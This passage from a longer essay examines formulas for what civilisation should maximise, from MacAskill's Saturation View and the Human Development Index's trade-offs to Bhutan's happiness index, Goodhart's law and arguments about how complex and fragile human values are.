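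The worry is more serious if the value-bearers are whole lives. The view would then favour people with unusual lives over people with ordinary ones, even when the ordinary people are worse off and would gain more. Counting experiences instead of lives weakens this effect, because someone with an ordinary life can still have unusual experiences. But it doesn't remove the effect, since the first experience of some trivial new pleasure could be worth more than a great joy that enough people have already had.

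### Cheap suffering

MacAskill considers the treatment of suffering the strongest argument against his view. If suffering saturates as happiness does, once there is enough of it, more makes hardly any difference. Suppose turquoise experiences in the nine-cell world already have a total wellbeing of −4,000. Doubling this to −8,000 lowers the value of the world by only 0.002. Adding a single experience with wellbeing 0.005 in an unlit central cell raises that value by almost 0.005. The view therefore implies that doubling the suffering and adding the faint pleasure is better than doing neither.

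One could avoid this by letting suffering add up without limit while happiness saturates. But then even a tiny chance of enough mild suffering would outweigh any utopia, and would be worse than the certainty of a billion galaxies of misery. This would bring back the fanaticism that the view was supposed to prevent.

MacAskill also argues that any theory with a limit on how bad things can get has a similar problem if it maximises expected value. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be empty or to already contain enormous suffering. An action would add one barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion lives of suffering if it isn't. If the universe with enormous suffering is already close enough to the limit, the extra suffering counts for so little that you should take the action, according to the theory. He concludes that we have to accept fanaticism, accept that extra suffering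 can count for almost nothing, or make decisions under risk in some other way.

He would make the limit on badness astronomically large, so that additional suffering counts for little only when there are already huge numbers of near-copies of it. If the limit is high enough, this answers a reader who worried that the view would discount the suffering of factory-farmed animals because their lives are so alike. But it doesn't make such discounting acceptable in principle, because the trillionth victim of a particular torture suffers as much as the first.

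Some readers thought that many kinds of torture were no worse than the same amount of one kind. MacAskill has mixed intuitions about this, and says that the Saturation View could treat all bad experiences as a single type. But if that type also saturated, further suffering of any kind would add little badness once there was enough suffering overall.

### Fitting the landscape to the verdicts

Many of the Saturation View's good results come from how MacAskill sets up the landscape. Forethought's draft acknowledges this, describing types, distances and the rest of the setup as "mathematical structures that generate the axiology we want". A commenter on his responses found one version of low-welfare confinement contrived. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects more generally to theorists deriving the best future from a map of their own intuitions.

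MacAskill's defence is that ethical theories should fit our considered judgments. We test the total view against our intuitions too, so it would be unfair to complain that he started with them. This is a good reply to someone who thinks fitting a theory to intuitions is always illegitimate. But if he chooses low-welfare confinement because it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, avoiding that conclusion is not much further evidence for his theory.

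The solutions are also less unified than they first appear. The flattening curve deals with monoculture, the ceiling with fanaticism, and low-welfare confinement with the Repugnant Conclusion. One could accept the curve without the ceiling, or both without confinement. Total utilitarians need none of these, and they can still support variety when it makes people happier.

No one yet has values for the distances, reaches and caps of real experiences, or a rule for when two experiences are the same. Depending on these choices, a future of only human-like lives might achieve half of all possible value or only a billionth. If it were a billionth, the formula would imply that we should spend far more on creating unfamiliar kinds of mind.

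## Indices of development and flourishing

Since 1990 the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has combined figures on life expectancy, years of schooling and income into one number for each country, the Human Development Index (HDI). UNDP uses it to compare countries, not to define the purpose of civilisation. But anyone who wants a formula of purpose that works with real data would probably start with something like the HDI, because governments already publish the figures it needs. The Saturation View instead requires distances between kinds of experience, which nobody can measure.

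### From capabilities to one number

The index is based largely on the ideas of the economist Amartya Sen. In a 1979 lecture, *Equality of What?*, he asked what we should compare when judging how well off people are. Income can be misleading because people differ in what they can do with it. A woman who uses a wheelchair may earn as much as her neighbour but be unable to get to the shops. Sen later added that satisfaction can also be misleading, because people adapt to their circumstances. Someone who has been poor all her life may have learned to want very little, and so say in a survey that she is happy.

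Sen proposed looking at what people are able to do and be. He called the things a person actually does or is, such as reading or being well nourished, "functionings". A person's capability is the range of functionings she could choose among. Someone fasting for religious reasons may eat as little as a famine victim, but the person fasting has the option of eating. Unlike hedonism or a desire theory, this is not quite an account of wellbeing, since a person can have excellent options and choose badly.

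Turning the approach into a formula requires a list of capabilities and a weight for each. Sen declined to fix either, because he thought societies should settle such questions by public discussion and could often agree on what was worse without a complete ranking. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum published a list of ten central capabilities, but she denied that more of one could make up for too little of another.

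Mahbub ul Haq, the Pakistani economist who started UNDP's annual Human Development Reports, wanted to measure development with a single number. Sen helped design the resulting Human Development Index, but recalled in the 1999 report that he had been sceptical of such a crude measure. Ul Haq had asked for one "of the same level of vulgarity as GNP" that took more account of people's lives. Sen came to think ul Haq had been right, because the crude number attracted readers to the detailed tables behind it. UNDP still explains the index in Sen's terms, saying it emphasises that people and their capabilities are the ultimate test of a country's development.

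### Calculating the index

The HDI is the geometric mean of three indices, which means that we multiply them and take the cube root:

HDI = (*I*health × *I*education × *I*income)^(1/3)

Each index shows how far a country has come from a minimum to a maximum:

*I* = (actual − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

UNDP's *HDR25 Technical Notes* (2025) set these bounds:

| Indicator | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
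| Life expectancy at birth | 20 years | 85 years |
| Expected years of schooling, for children | 0 | 18 |
| Mean years of schooling, for adults | 0 | 15 |
| Income per person, in 2021 dollars adjusted for prices | $100 | $75,000 |

The Human Development Index sets its minimum life expectancy at 20 years because no country in the twentieth century had a lower one. It caps expected schooling at 18 years, which is enough for a master's degree in most countries. The education index is the simple average of the scores for expected and mean years of schooling. UNDP uses the logarithm of income because it reasons that an extra dollar expands people's capabilities less when they are already rich. Income above $75,000 per person does not raise a country's score.

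India is a useful example because it has just crossed a threshold. Rediff's *India Breaks Into High Human Development League For First Time* (2026) gives its life expectancy in 2025 as 72.5 years, with 13 expected and 7.3 mean years of schooling. Jagran Josh's *Human Development Report 2026* puts income at $10,332 per person. With the bounds above:

*I*health = (72.5 − 20) / (85 − 20) = 0.808

*I*education = (13/18 + 7.3/15) / 2 = 0.604

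*I*income = ln(10,332/100) / ln(75,000/100) = 0.701

HDI = (0.808 × 0.604 × 0.701)^(1/3) = 0.699

UNDP's own figure is 0.700, and rounding in the inputs is enough to explain the gap. "High human development" starts at 0.700, so the headline about India depended on the third decimal place. India ranked 127th of 193 countries, with Iceland first at 0.975 and South Sudan last at 0.410.

These are averages, so they don't show who gets the schooling or the income. UNDP also publishes a version that lowers each index according to how unequally people share in it. This version replaces the ordinary average across people with the geometric mean, which amounts to adding logarithms, so levels of 9 and 1 count as 3 each instead of 5. This lowers India's HDI from 0.700 to 0.490. UNDP still can't tell whether the people who die young are also the ones who never went to school, because the figures come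 from different surveys.

### What multiplication changed

Until 2010, UNDP took the arithmetic mean of the three indices, so a country with indices of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 scored the same as one with 0.7 in each. The geometric mean gives the first country only 0.62, which makes a very low index in one dimension harder to offset with high indices in the others.

In 2010, the use of a geometric mean drastically lowered Zimbabwe's HDI. UNDP had set the minimum income at $163, the lowest on record, which Zimbabwe itself had reached two years earlier. Income there had since recovered to $176, so its income index was about 0.01. Multiplying by such a small number gave Zimbabwe an HDI of 0.140, the lowest in the world. A plain average of the same three indices would have been about 0.32.

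Multiplication also changed how much extra income offsets the loss of a year of life expectancy in the index. Nobody at UNDP chose this exchange rate directly, but we can derive it. Let *L* be life expectancy and *Y* income per person.

1. One more year of life expectancy raises the health index by a proportion of 1/(*L* − 20).
2. A small loss of income, Δ*Y*, lowers the income index by a proportion of Δ*Y*/(*Y* × ln(*Y*/100)).
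3. Because the HDI is the cube root of a product, it stays the same when these two proportions are equal.

So one year of life expectancy offsets an income loss of about:

Δ*Y* = *Y* × ln(*Y*/100) / (*L* − 20)

If we average the indices instead, the same reasoning gives *Y* × ln(750)/65, or about 10% of income in every country. The first and last rows of this table are invented.

| Country | Income | Life expectancy | Value of a year, multiplying | Value of a year, averaging |
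|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very poor | $500 | 55 | $23 | $51 |
| Benin, 2023 | $3,806 | 60.8 | $339 | $388 |
| India, 2025 | $10,332 | 72.5 | $913 | $1,052 |
| Rich | $70,000 | 83 | $7,279 | $7,129 |

### Ravallion's objection

In *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2010), the economist Martin Ravallion calculated how much income the new index treats as equal to an extra year of life. The figure was 51 cents in Zimbabwe and nearly $9,000 in the richest countries. Under the old formula, Zimbabwe's figure would have been about $18. Ravallion warned that a poor country's HDI could rise with a little economic growth while its health system collapsed. If Zimbabwe's income had grown by 5%, for example, its life expectancy could have fallen from 47 to below 37 without lowering its HDI.

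By contrast, he thought the index overvalued schooling. In India today, one more mean year of schooling raises the index enough to offset a loss of about $2,600, or a quarter of income. Estimates of how much a year of schooling adds to earnings are usually closer to a tenth. Schooling may be valuable for other reasons, but someone should then state those reasons and how much they count.

Jeni Klugman, Francisco Rodríguez and Hyung-Jin Choi, who had worked on the new index, defended it in *The HDI 2010: New Controversies, Old Critiques* (2011). They argued that Ravallion was reading it as a measure of welfare that puts a price on human life, when it measures capabilities. A dollar buys a poor person far more capability than it buys a rich person, so it takes fewer dollars to match a year of life in a poor country. They also said the index was never meant for governments to maximise.

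The point about dollars is right, but it explains only part of the gap. If income counted logarithmically, a year of life would be worth roughly the same share of income everywhere, as it was under the old formula. Ravallion's figures come to 0.3% of income in Zimbabwe and 11% in Qatar. The rest of the gap arises because Zimbabwe's income was so close to the formula's minimum. UNDP later lowered that minimum to $100, which would have raised the value of a Zimbabwean year of life from 51 cents to almost $4 without any change in Zimbabwe or in the worth of its people's lives.

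Odd exchange rates between dimensions are acceptable in a rough league table, but a formula for what civilisation should maximise needs defensible ones, because its sole purpose is to rank histories. Ravallion accepted trade-offs but wanted UNDP to state them. He recommended another way of combining the three dimensions that would still favour balanced development without placing such a low value on life in the poorest countries.

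### Enough of everything in Bhutan

Bhutan's Gross National Happiness index largely avoids trading income against life by counting whether people have enough. Its fourth king made the phrase famous in the 1970s, and the constitution of 2008 commits the state to promoting the conditions for it. The Centre for Bhutan Studies calculates the index from a national survey, with a method that Sabina Alkire and James Foster developed for measuring poverty:

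1. Interviewers collect answers on 33 indicators in nine equally weighted domains. These are psychological wellbeing, health, education, time use, culture, governance, community, ecology and living standards.
2. Each indicator has a level that counts as sufficient, such as six years of schooling or eight hours of sleep. Anything above that level makes no difference.
3. A person counts as happy if she has enough in indicators that carry at least 66% of the weight.
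4. If *H* is the share of people who are happy, and *S* is the average share of the weight in which everyone else has enough, then:

GNH = *H* + (1 − *H*) × *S*

In the 2022 survey, 48.1% of people were happy by this standard, and the rest had enough in about 58% of the weighted indicators. The index was therefore 0.481 + 0.519 × 0.58, or about 0.78, up from 0.743 in 2010.

Under this method, a millionaire's second million adds nothing to the score, and nobody has to compare the strength of two people's feelings. But the 66% rule lets sufficiency in some domains make up for large shortfalls in others. A woman who falls short in every indicator of health, living standards and psychological wellbeing still counts as happy if she has enough in the other six of the nine domains.

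The cutoff also gives a government odd reasons to help some people before others. Suppose one person has enough in 20% of the weighted indicators and another has enough in 60%. Raising the first person to 60% improves the index by as much as raising the second to 70%, because the second person then passes the cutoff and counts in full. Raising the second person is probably much cheaper. Once someone has passed the cutoff, helping her further doesn't raise the index.

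Other critics object to what Bhutan's Gross National Happiness index measures. One indicator concerns Driglam Namzha, the traditional code of dress and manners. The government made the code compulsory in the late 1980s, and by the early 1990s around 100,000 Nepali-speaking people had fled or been driven out of the country. Human rights groups have said that talk of happiness drew attention away from these people. The survey also leaves them out, because it covers only people who live in Bhutan. Any average of this kind can rise when unhappy people leave, a problem discussed earlier in connection with populations.

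When Tshering Tobgay became prime minister of Bhutan in 2013, he said that the slogan "Gross National Happiness" had distracted some politicians from their work. Bhutan also ranks fairly low in surveys of life satisfaction, coming 95th of 156 countries in the World Happiness Report for 2019. Supporters can reasonably answer that Gross National Happiness was never meant to measure satisfaction alone.

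### Return on Flourishing

A recent proposal adds a price tag. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, want to judge policies, companies and especially AI systems by what they do for human flourishing, and not only by profit or by how long they hold people's attention. They define flourishing as a weighted sum of physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing:

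*F* = ω₁*PW* + ω₂*EW* + ω₃*FW* + ω₄*RW* + ω₅*SW* + ω₆*PLW*

The weights add up to 1 and represent what a society cares about. "Return on Flourishing" is then the change in flourishing divided by the resources that went into it:

*RoF* = Δ*F* / *C*

Suppose a firm brings in software that raises its workers' financial wellbeing from 60 to 80, while their scores for relationships fall from 60 to 50 and for sense of meaning from 60 to 54. If all six dimensions have equal weight and the other three stay at 60, flourishing rises by 4/6, or about 0.67. The return is positive even though the workers are lonelier and find their jobs more pointless.

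Ruan and colleagues would not approve the software on that basis. They would ordinarily require five things before anyone expands such a scheme:

- The return is positive compared with what would have happened otherwise.
- No important dimension falls below a threshold agreed beforehand.
- No group that the scheme substantially affects suffers an unacceptable loss.
- The result holds up under other reasonable weights, measures and time periods.
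- No feasible alternative does better.

They want the people affected to have a say in the thresholds and weights, rather than leaving the choice to the company selling the software. They also say that their measure is not "a ready-made universal reward function" and that nobody has calibrated or tested it yet.

The first condition corrects a flaw in one version of the formula, which subtracts this year's flourishing from next year's. If a youth club opens in a declining town and flourishing falls from 60 to 58, that version gives a negative return, even if flourishing would have fallen to 55 without the club. Comparing with feasible alternatives matters too, because ratios favour small projects. A leaflet that costs 1 and adds 2 has a better return than a hospital that costs 100 and adds 100. If we have enough money for the hospital but not for both, we should usually build the hospital.

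With all five conditions in place, though, most of the ethical judgment goes into deciding which losses are unacceptable, and the formula adds fairly little. The proposal also includes an objective for AI systems, α times profit or output plus β times *F*, with β growing as material goods become abundant. None of the five conditions appears in that sum, so a system that maximised it could sacrifice relationships for money, which the conditions are supposed to prevent.

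### Goodhart's law

Each of these indices is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when governments use them for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The schooling figures in the HDI show how this could happen. If India kept every child enrolled for one extra year, its HDI would rise by about 0.011, even if the children learned nothing. According to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026), the world's HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025. Years at school are a reasonable guide to education as long as schools are trying to teach, but a worse one when a ministry needs the number to go up.

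Cheating isn't necessary for a proxy to fail. The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two goods, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. The true value of a situation is *x* + *y*, neither can fall below zero, and limited resources require that:

2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20

Each further unit of either good therefore costs twice as much as the one before. Suppose we start with 3 of each and can measure only happiness, so we set out to maximise that. One possible path runs as follows:

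| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

At first, spare resources let happiness rise without any loss of beauty, so the proxy and the true value rise together. After that, more happiness means less beauty. The last 0.05 gain in happiness reduces beauty by 0.70, but nobody is measuring beauty. The best possible result would have been about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64.

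Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved in 2020 that this final state is typical of such cases. Everything the proxy leaves out ends up at its minimum, because if any beauty were left, we could still raise the proxy by giving up a little of it and spending the resources on happiness.

Neth offers two conditions for telling whether that is a disaster. The first, Minimal Balance, holds if every best achievable state contains more than the minimum of at least one thing the proxy leaves out. Maximising the proxy then misses the best outcome. The second and stronger condition, Actual Balance, holds if something the proxy leaves out is above its minimum today, and any achievable state with that thing at its minimum would be worse than what we have now. Maximising the proxy then eventually does more harm than leaving things alone.

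Both conditions hold in the example, since we began with 6 and ended with 4.25. If we had begun with 2 of each, only Minimal Balance would hold. Maximising happiness would still miss the best outcome, but 4.25 would be slightly better than the initial 4. So using a crude proxy may be worth the risk for a very poor country but not for one that already has a lot to lose.

The proof assumes that everything the proxy omits uses up resources, but some omitted things produce more than they use. Friendship seems to help people live longer, for instance, so a government that cared only about life expectancy would have a reason to protect it. The result also concerns the long run, under unlimited pressure to raise the proxy. Neth accepts that a proxy can do good for a while, and suggests that we stop, or look for a better proxy, once we notice things getting worse.

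### Value capture

Noticing requires somebody who still cares about beauty. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes how people can lose that concern. Someone with rich, subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified, usually numerical version of them, and she comes to base her decisions on that version instead. For example, she buys a fitness tracker to get healthier and ends up caring about her step count, or a student goes to university out of curiosity and leaves caring about grades.

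Value capture differs from Goodhart's law, under which a government may still want educated children and be disappointed to find that it only has enrolled ones. After value capture, the government is not disappointed, because raising the number has become its goal. Neth's remedy is then much harder to apply, because the people who should call a halt see only that the score is rising.

Nguyen's main objection would apply even if the score did no measurable damage. Institutions design metrics that strangers can compare across many settings, so they leave out whatever matters only in one place. Before magazines ranked American law schools, applicants had to ask what they wanted from a legal career and which school suited it. A ranking lets them skip those questions. A person who adopts a ready-made value gives up the chance to adjust it to her own life, and a civilisation with a single official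 formula would do the same on the largest possible scale.

But people can benefit from adopting a ready-made value. Someone who has never thought about her health may do well to start by counting her steps. Nguyen's argument is strongest when people already have more thoughtful values to lose, which is also when Actual Balance is most likely to hold.

### Goals that nobody measures

Defenders of indices reply that a goal without a number usually gets no attention. When ul Haq proposed the HDI, the alternative was GNP, which ministers were already using, rather than a careful public discussion of capabilities. If we reject every new proxy for being incomplete, the existing one stays in use, and it may be worse.

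For the same reason, Ruan and colleagues give relationships and meaning separate terms. They think people are otherwise most likely to neglect these dimensions. A person's loneliness score can stay level while she spends fewer hours with her family and has fewer people to call when she is ill, so they would track those hours and contacts as well.

In *The Cult of Optimization*, published in The Ideas Letter, Phil Tinline quotes the technology journalist Kevin Kelly's answer to critics who said that only things like meaningful happiness count: "Meaningfulness is very hard to measure, which makes it very hard to optimize." Tinline thinks this attitude leads people to dismiss whatever has no measure. He asks how anyone would quantify kindness, social peace or the concentration of power.

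Kelly is right that we can't maximise what we can't measure, but we can often protect it. A town can keep its old square because people love it, without scoring it. Parents can raise kind children without an index of kindness. The defenders' reply is much stronger for large institutions, where officials have to justify their spending to people who have never seen what it pays for.

A number can also show that an older proxy, in this case economic growth, no longer tracks development. Down To Earth's *Global human development progress hits 35-year low* reports that the world economy is still growing by about 2.3% a year while human development has almost stalled. If income per person had grown that fast, it would have raised the global HDI by about 0.001 on its own, which matches the entire rise in 2025, and health and education would have added almost nothing.

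UNDP's new Nature Relationship Index covers other things that the HDI leaves out, such as clean air and water, natural habitats and access to open spaces in cities. Countries with low human development average 0.62 on it and those with very high human development 0.61, so a country's HDI doesn't show how well it does on nature. UNDP publishes the new index separately, which stops a government from using higher incomes to hide the loss of a forest but leaves open how much income a forest is worth.

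## Formulas with many terms and the complexity of human values

UNDP could add nature to its index as a fourth term and loneliness as a fifth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of artificial intelligence, thinks a complete formula for what people care about would need a great many terms. In *Fake Utility Functions* (2007), he describes people who believe they have found one great principle behind all other values and often want to make it the only goal of a superintelligent machine. In a companion post, *Fake Fake Utility Functions*, he says happiness is one of the principles he hears more often.

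A utility function can contain any number of terms, so it doesn't have to be simple. Yudkowsky thinks that human values need many terms. A mother's love for her daughter doesn't derive from some other value, and her love for her husband is a separate value. Evolution produced such attachments because they helped our ancestors reproduce, but people don't feel them as a means to reproduction.

He also has a test for anyone who proposes a single principle. Someone who wants a machine to maximise complexity might say that it would encourage mothers to love their children, because the relationship is so complex. But the machine would look for whatever was most complex, which probably wouldn't be a family. Defending complexity by pointing to parental love also suggests that the person really values parental love. Someone who valued only complexity would have to say that a mother's love would matter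 less if it became simpler. Ostwald, who derived justice from energy, would likewise have to say that injustice is bad only because it wastes energy.

The philosopher William Frankena listed things that people seem to value for their own sake, including life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, justice, power, freedom, security, adventure and a good reputation, and ended the list with "etc." Hedonism is a theory of what is good for people, not of what they aim at, so a hedonist can agree that people pursue all of these, and Yudkowsky's evidence doesn't refute her. But if she wants everyone to adopt her formula, she is asking most of them to give up things they care about.

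People also have drives they would rather lose. An online article on *fun theory*, the study of what would make a future worth living in, gives bloodlust as an example. So even a complete description of what people value would need editing before it could serve as a formula for civilisation's purpose.

### How far values compress

A formula with twenty terms would still fit on a page, but defining those terms would take more space than the formula itself. A definition of "friendship", for example, would have to distinguish a friend from a flatterer, and a quarrel between friends from the end of a friendship.

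*Complexity of value*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, states the thesis in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. A very short program can print a million alternating zeros and ones, but one that prints the results of a million coin tosses would almost certainly have to contain nearly all of them. Yudkowsky thinks human morality is more like the coin tosses, and compares turning it into a simple utility function to compressing a large computer file to 10 bits, which can distinguish only 1,024 (2¹⁰) files.

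Nobody has measured the complexity of human values. If our values came entirely from our genes, a perfect description of them would need no more information than the human genome, which is roughly 750 megabytes, but upbringing and culture add to them. A much shorter formula might still be good enough if small errors do little harm, just as we can compress a photograph to a tenth of its size and still recognise the person in it.

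### Leaving out one value

Yudkowsky thinks that some small errors in specifying human values would be disastrous. LessWrong calls this thesis the fragility of value, and compares it to dialling nine of the ten digits of a friend's phone number correctly, which doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend. Yudkowsky's best-known example is boredom. A mind with every human value except boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he lists boredom, sympathy and consciousness as the three values whose loss would do the most harm. But he adds that we might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved only those few, which suggests that a very incomplete list could still preserve a good deal of what we value.

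The researcher Katja Grace, in *but exactly how complex and fragile*, isn't convinced that an approximation would lose nearly everything. She compares Yudkowsky's examples, which leave out some value entirely, to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A computer that learns from many pictures of faces makes other kinds of mistakes, and most of the faces it generates look right. She guesses that a description of human flourishing learned from many examples would also be much closer than one somebody wrote by hand. Even a written description might come close if a hundred people spent a hundred years on it.

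Grace also thinks the harm depends on whether people can correct their mistakes. Companies and political movements already pursue goals that differ from what most people want, and laws and social pressure restrain them. She says she is confused about the argument and doesn't claim to have proved that approximations are safe. One reader replied that anything trying hard enough to maximise a learned model of morality would find the bugs in it.

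Some kinds of error do far more harm than others. *Formalizing the fragility of values* points out that putting a minus sign in front of a formula is a tiny change that makes the worst outcome look like the best. But small changes usually have small effects. If the ideal holiday lasts 10 days, and a holiday's value falls by the square of its difference from 10, someone who aims for 10.1 days loses only 0.01.

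In his essay *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the closest thing he has seen to a general argument for the fragility of value. Two formulas may match on the futures we normally consider but diverge on the far larger range that a powerful optimiser could reach, which is an extreme case of Goodhart's law. He doesn't think this proves that a formula must be exactly right, and he notes that the argument would also apply to differences between people. Some of his friends would be happy with a future of experience machines, or of a single blissful experience repeated endlessly, both of which Yudkowsky gives as examples of futures without value. If values are that fragile, a formula that suited one person perfectly could be nearly worthless to someone else.

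### A future's value as a product

Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in "No Easy Eutopia", part of MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), that a single flaw could remove most of a future's value. They call a future mostly great if it is at least half as good as the best one humanity could feasibly achieve. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are happy, free and at peace. It could still fall far short if, for example, its people treated digital minds badly, or stayed in one solar system when they could have settled many.

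Their toy model multiplies several factors, such as happiness, freedom and variety, each between 0 and 1:

*V* = *x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₙ

If a future scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth, its value, the product of the factors, is about 0.07, although the factors average 0.74. Doubling the weak factor to 0.2 would double that value, while raising one of the others from 0.9 to 1 would increase it by only 11%.

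Suppose each of the five factors is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Each averages ½, so the product averages (½)⁵, which is 1/32 or about 0.03. The table compares multiplying the factors with adding them and dividing by five. The last column shows the fifth root of the product, similar to the cube root used in the HDI.

| | Product | Sum divided by five | Fifth root of product |
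|---|---|---|---|
| Average future | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Better than 75% of futures | 0.034 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Better than 99.9% of futures | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Share of futures at least half as good as that | 1.5% | 69% | 41% |

If we treat the 99.9% row as the best feasible future, mostly great futures are rare when we multiply the factors and common when we add them. The factors are the same in every column, so only the way we combine them makes the difference. Multiplying is plausible for some pairs of goods. For example, a life of great freedom and constant agony is less than half as good as one of great freedom and joy. Multiplying is less plausible for knowledge and beauty, since a society without any art could still have valuable science.

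The fifth root of the product ranks all futures in the same order as the product itself, but makes mostly great futures far more common. So we can't defend the pessimistic result just by saying that a good future needs all five factors. Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to define amounts of value, as Harsanyi did. On their definition, the product implies that a 33% chance of a perfect future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed 0.8 on every factor. With the fifth root, the chance would have to be above 80%. Many people who agree that all five factors matter would refuse a two-in-three risk of extinction.

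The result also depends on the number of factors. With ten, the average product would be 1/1,024. The calculation assumes that the factors are independent, but a wise society would probably do well on several at once. If all five always had the same value, the average would be 1/6. Since no factor can be negative, the product can't represent a future worse than extinction.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue, without relying on multiplication, that a mostly great future is easy to reach only under a narrow and rather implausible group of theories. If value grows in proportion to the resources people put to good use, even an ideal civilisation confined to the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of what is possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. If value has a low enough ceiling, a civilisation in one solar system might achieve most of the possible value.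 But if good and bad things each have their own ceiling, a civilisation spread over 10²² stars could lose half its value by misusing just one.

They don't conclude that humanity will miss the target. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but engineers have built many because they set out to.

### A formula for fun

In *A Formula for Fun* (June 2026), a LessWrong user tried to put all his wishes for the far future into one expression. He says the project began as a joke and largely remains one. He wanted to discover his own preferences, not to tell anyone else what to aim for.

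He assumes that we already know which experiences are truly good, and calls their density at each place and time "fun". Fun then forms a field across the whole future, high wherever some mind is flourishing and zero in empty space. One could add up the field, which gives the total view, or count how many different kinds of good experience ever occur, or measure how fast fun is growing. He is most drawn to the second and compares it to filling a glass, where the size of the glass is the range of good things that physics allows. He wanted a formula that included all three as special cases, so he turned each of his wishes into a term:

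| Term | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Every joy counts, but repeats count for less | Endless copies, and also a nearly empty cosmos |
| A floor under the worst-off | Abandoning some beings for the sake of the rest |
| A reward for the greatest heights | A future that is never better than pleasant |
| A reward for developing new kinds of fun | Using everything up early and then coasting |
| A penalty for sustained decline within a life | Lives that get steadily worse |
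| A price on usable energy | Wasting a supply that nobody can replace |

The penalty for decline depends on the order of events within a life, which Ord's area under a curve leaves out. The first term has the same aim as the Saturation View.

Some of the terms conflict. Suppose two people could have levels of 9 and 1, or of 5 each, with the same total. The floor term favours the equal pair by 4 units and the reward for heights favours the unequal pair by 4, so the choice depends on how much weight each term gets. He thinks suitable settings would avoid many of the bad results he found, but someone still has to choose those settings.

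### Averaging over rival theories

The writer admits that he may be wrong about what is good. His formula therefore scores each plan under several theories of value, and combines the average score with the scores under the theories on which the plan does worst. It then selects the physically possible plan with the highest combined score. Suppose one plan scores 9, 8 and 1 under three theories, and another scores 5 under all three. The first plan has the higher average, 6 to 5. If the average and the worst score have equal weight, the second plan has the higher combined score, 5 to 3.5.

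This calculation needs a common scale, so that 5 on one theory means as much as 5 on another. It is the problem of comparing Priya's utility with Tom's again, with theories in place of people. Moorhouse and MacAskill show how much depends on the scale, using three versions of utilitarianism that we think equally likely to be true:

- Value has no limit in either direction, so a common-sense utopia has only 0.0001 of the value of the best future, and the worst future is as bad as the best is good.
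- Value has an upper and a lower limit. The common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 of the best future, and the worst future is again as bad as the best is good.
- Value has only an upper limit. The common-sense utopia is again worth 0.8, but the worst future is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good.

A safe plan has a 90% chance of producing the common-sense utopia and a 5% chance each of producing the best future and extinction. An ambitious plan has a 70% chance of producing the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst future. On the first scale below, extinction has a value of 0 and the best future a value of 1 under every theory. On the second scale, the worst future has the same value under the unlimited theory and the theory with only an upper limit. Matching these values multiplies all the unlimited theory's numbers from the first scale by 10,000.

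| Theory | Safe, first scale | Ambitious, first scale | Safe, second scale | Ambitious, second scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0.05 | 0.6 | 501 | 6,000 |
| Both limits | 0.77 | 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Upper limit only | 0.77 | −999.3 | 0.77 | −999.3 |
| Average | 0.53 | −332.7 | 167 | 1,667 |

The ambitious plan is far worse than extinction on the first scale, but about ten times as good as the safe plan on the second. This difference comes only from how we convert value between the theories, since our views about the theories are the same in both cases.

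MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the first scale because it depends on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. Anyone using the first scale would then have had to give the unlimited theory less than a billionth of its earlier weight in the same decisions, which seems absurd. MacAskill and Moorhouse find the second scale more plausible but don't claim to have settled the question. So a formula that averages over ethical theories still depends on an ethical judgement about how to compare them.

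### When two experiences count as the same

*A Formula for Fun* tests its formula against an imagined adversary who can't change any of the terms but can decide when two experiences count as the same. This adversary could ruin the future in at least four ways.

A simplified discount illustrates two of them. The first experience of a kind is worth 1, and each repeat is worth half as much as the one before, so the total value of any kind stays below 2. A thousand sunsets are then worth almost 2 if they are all the same kind of experience, and 1,000 if each is a different kind.

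If the adversary chooses a very coarse rule, there might be only ten kinds of experience. No future could then be worth more than 20, and seven experiences of each kind would provide 99% of that. Because the formula penalises energy use, the best-scoring future would contain only about 70 experiences in an otherwise empty universe.

If the rule for what counts as a repeat is very fine, almost nothing does, and the discount disappears. The formula becomes a plain sum and leads again to the Repugnant Conclusion, because the plan that scores highest is to fill the universe with minds whose lives are barely good and differ only in ways that none of them would notice.

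The adversary can also make the rule slightly inconsistent, so that a few experiences in a loop always count as new. Or he can choose a rule that counts the differences that are easiest to produce as the largest. If a change of wallpaper counted as a bigger difference than the one between grief and joy, the universe would fill up with easily made variations.

Human boredom doesn't supply an obvious rule either. Yudkowsky points out in *In Praise of Boredom* that we don't want to get bored with breathing, although we make the same movements for decades.

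### Three repairs

The writer first repairs the formula by comparing each new experience with the whole region of experience that minds have already explored, instead of with past experiences one at a time. Repeating a loop of three experiences then adds nothing to the score, because the first pass has already covered their region.

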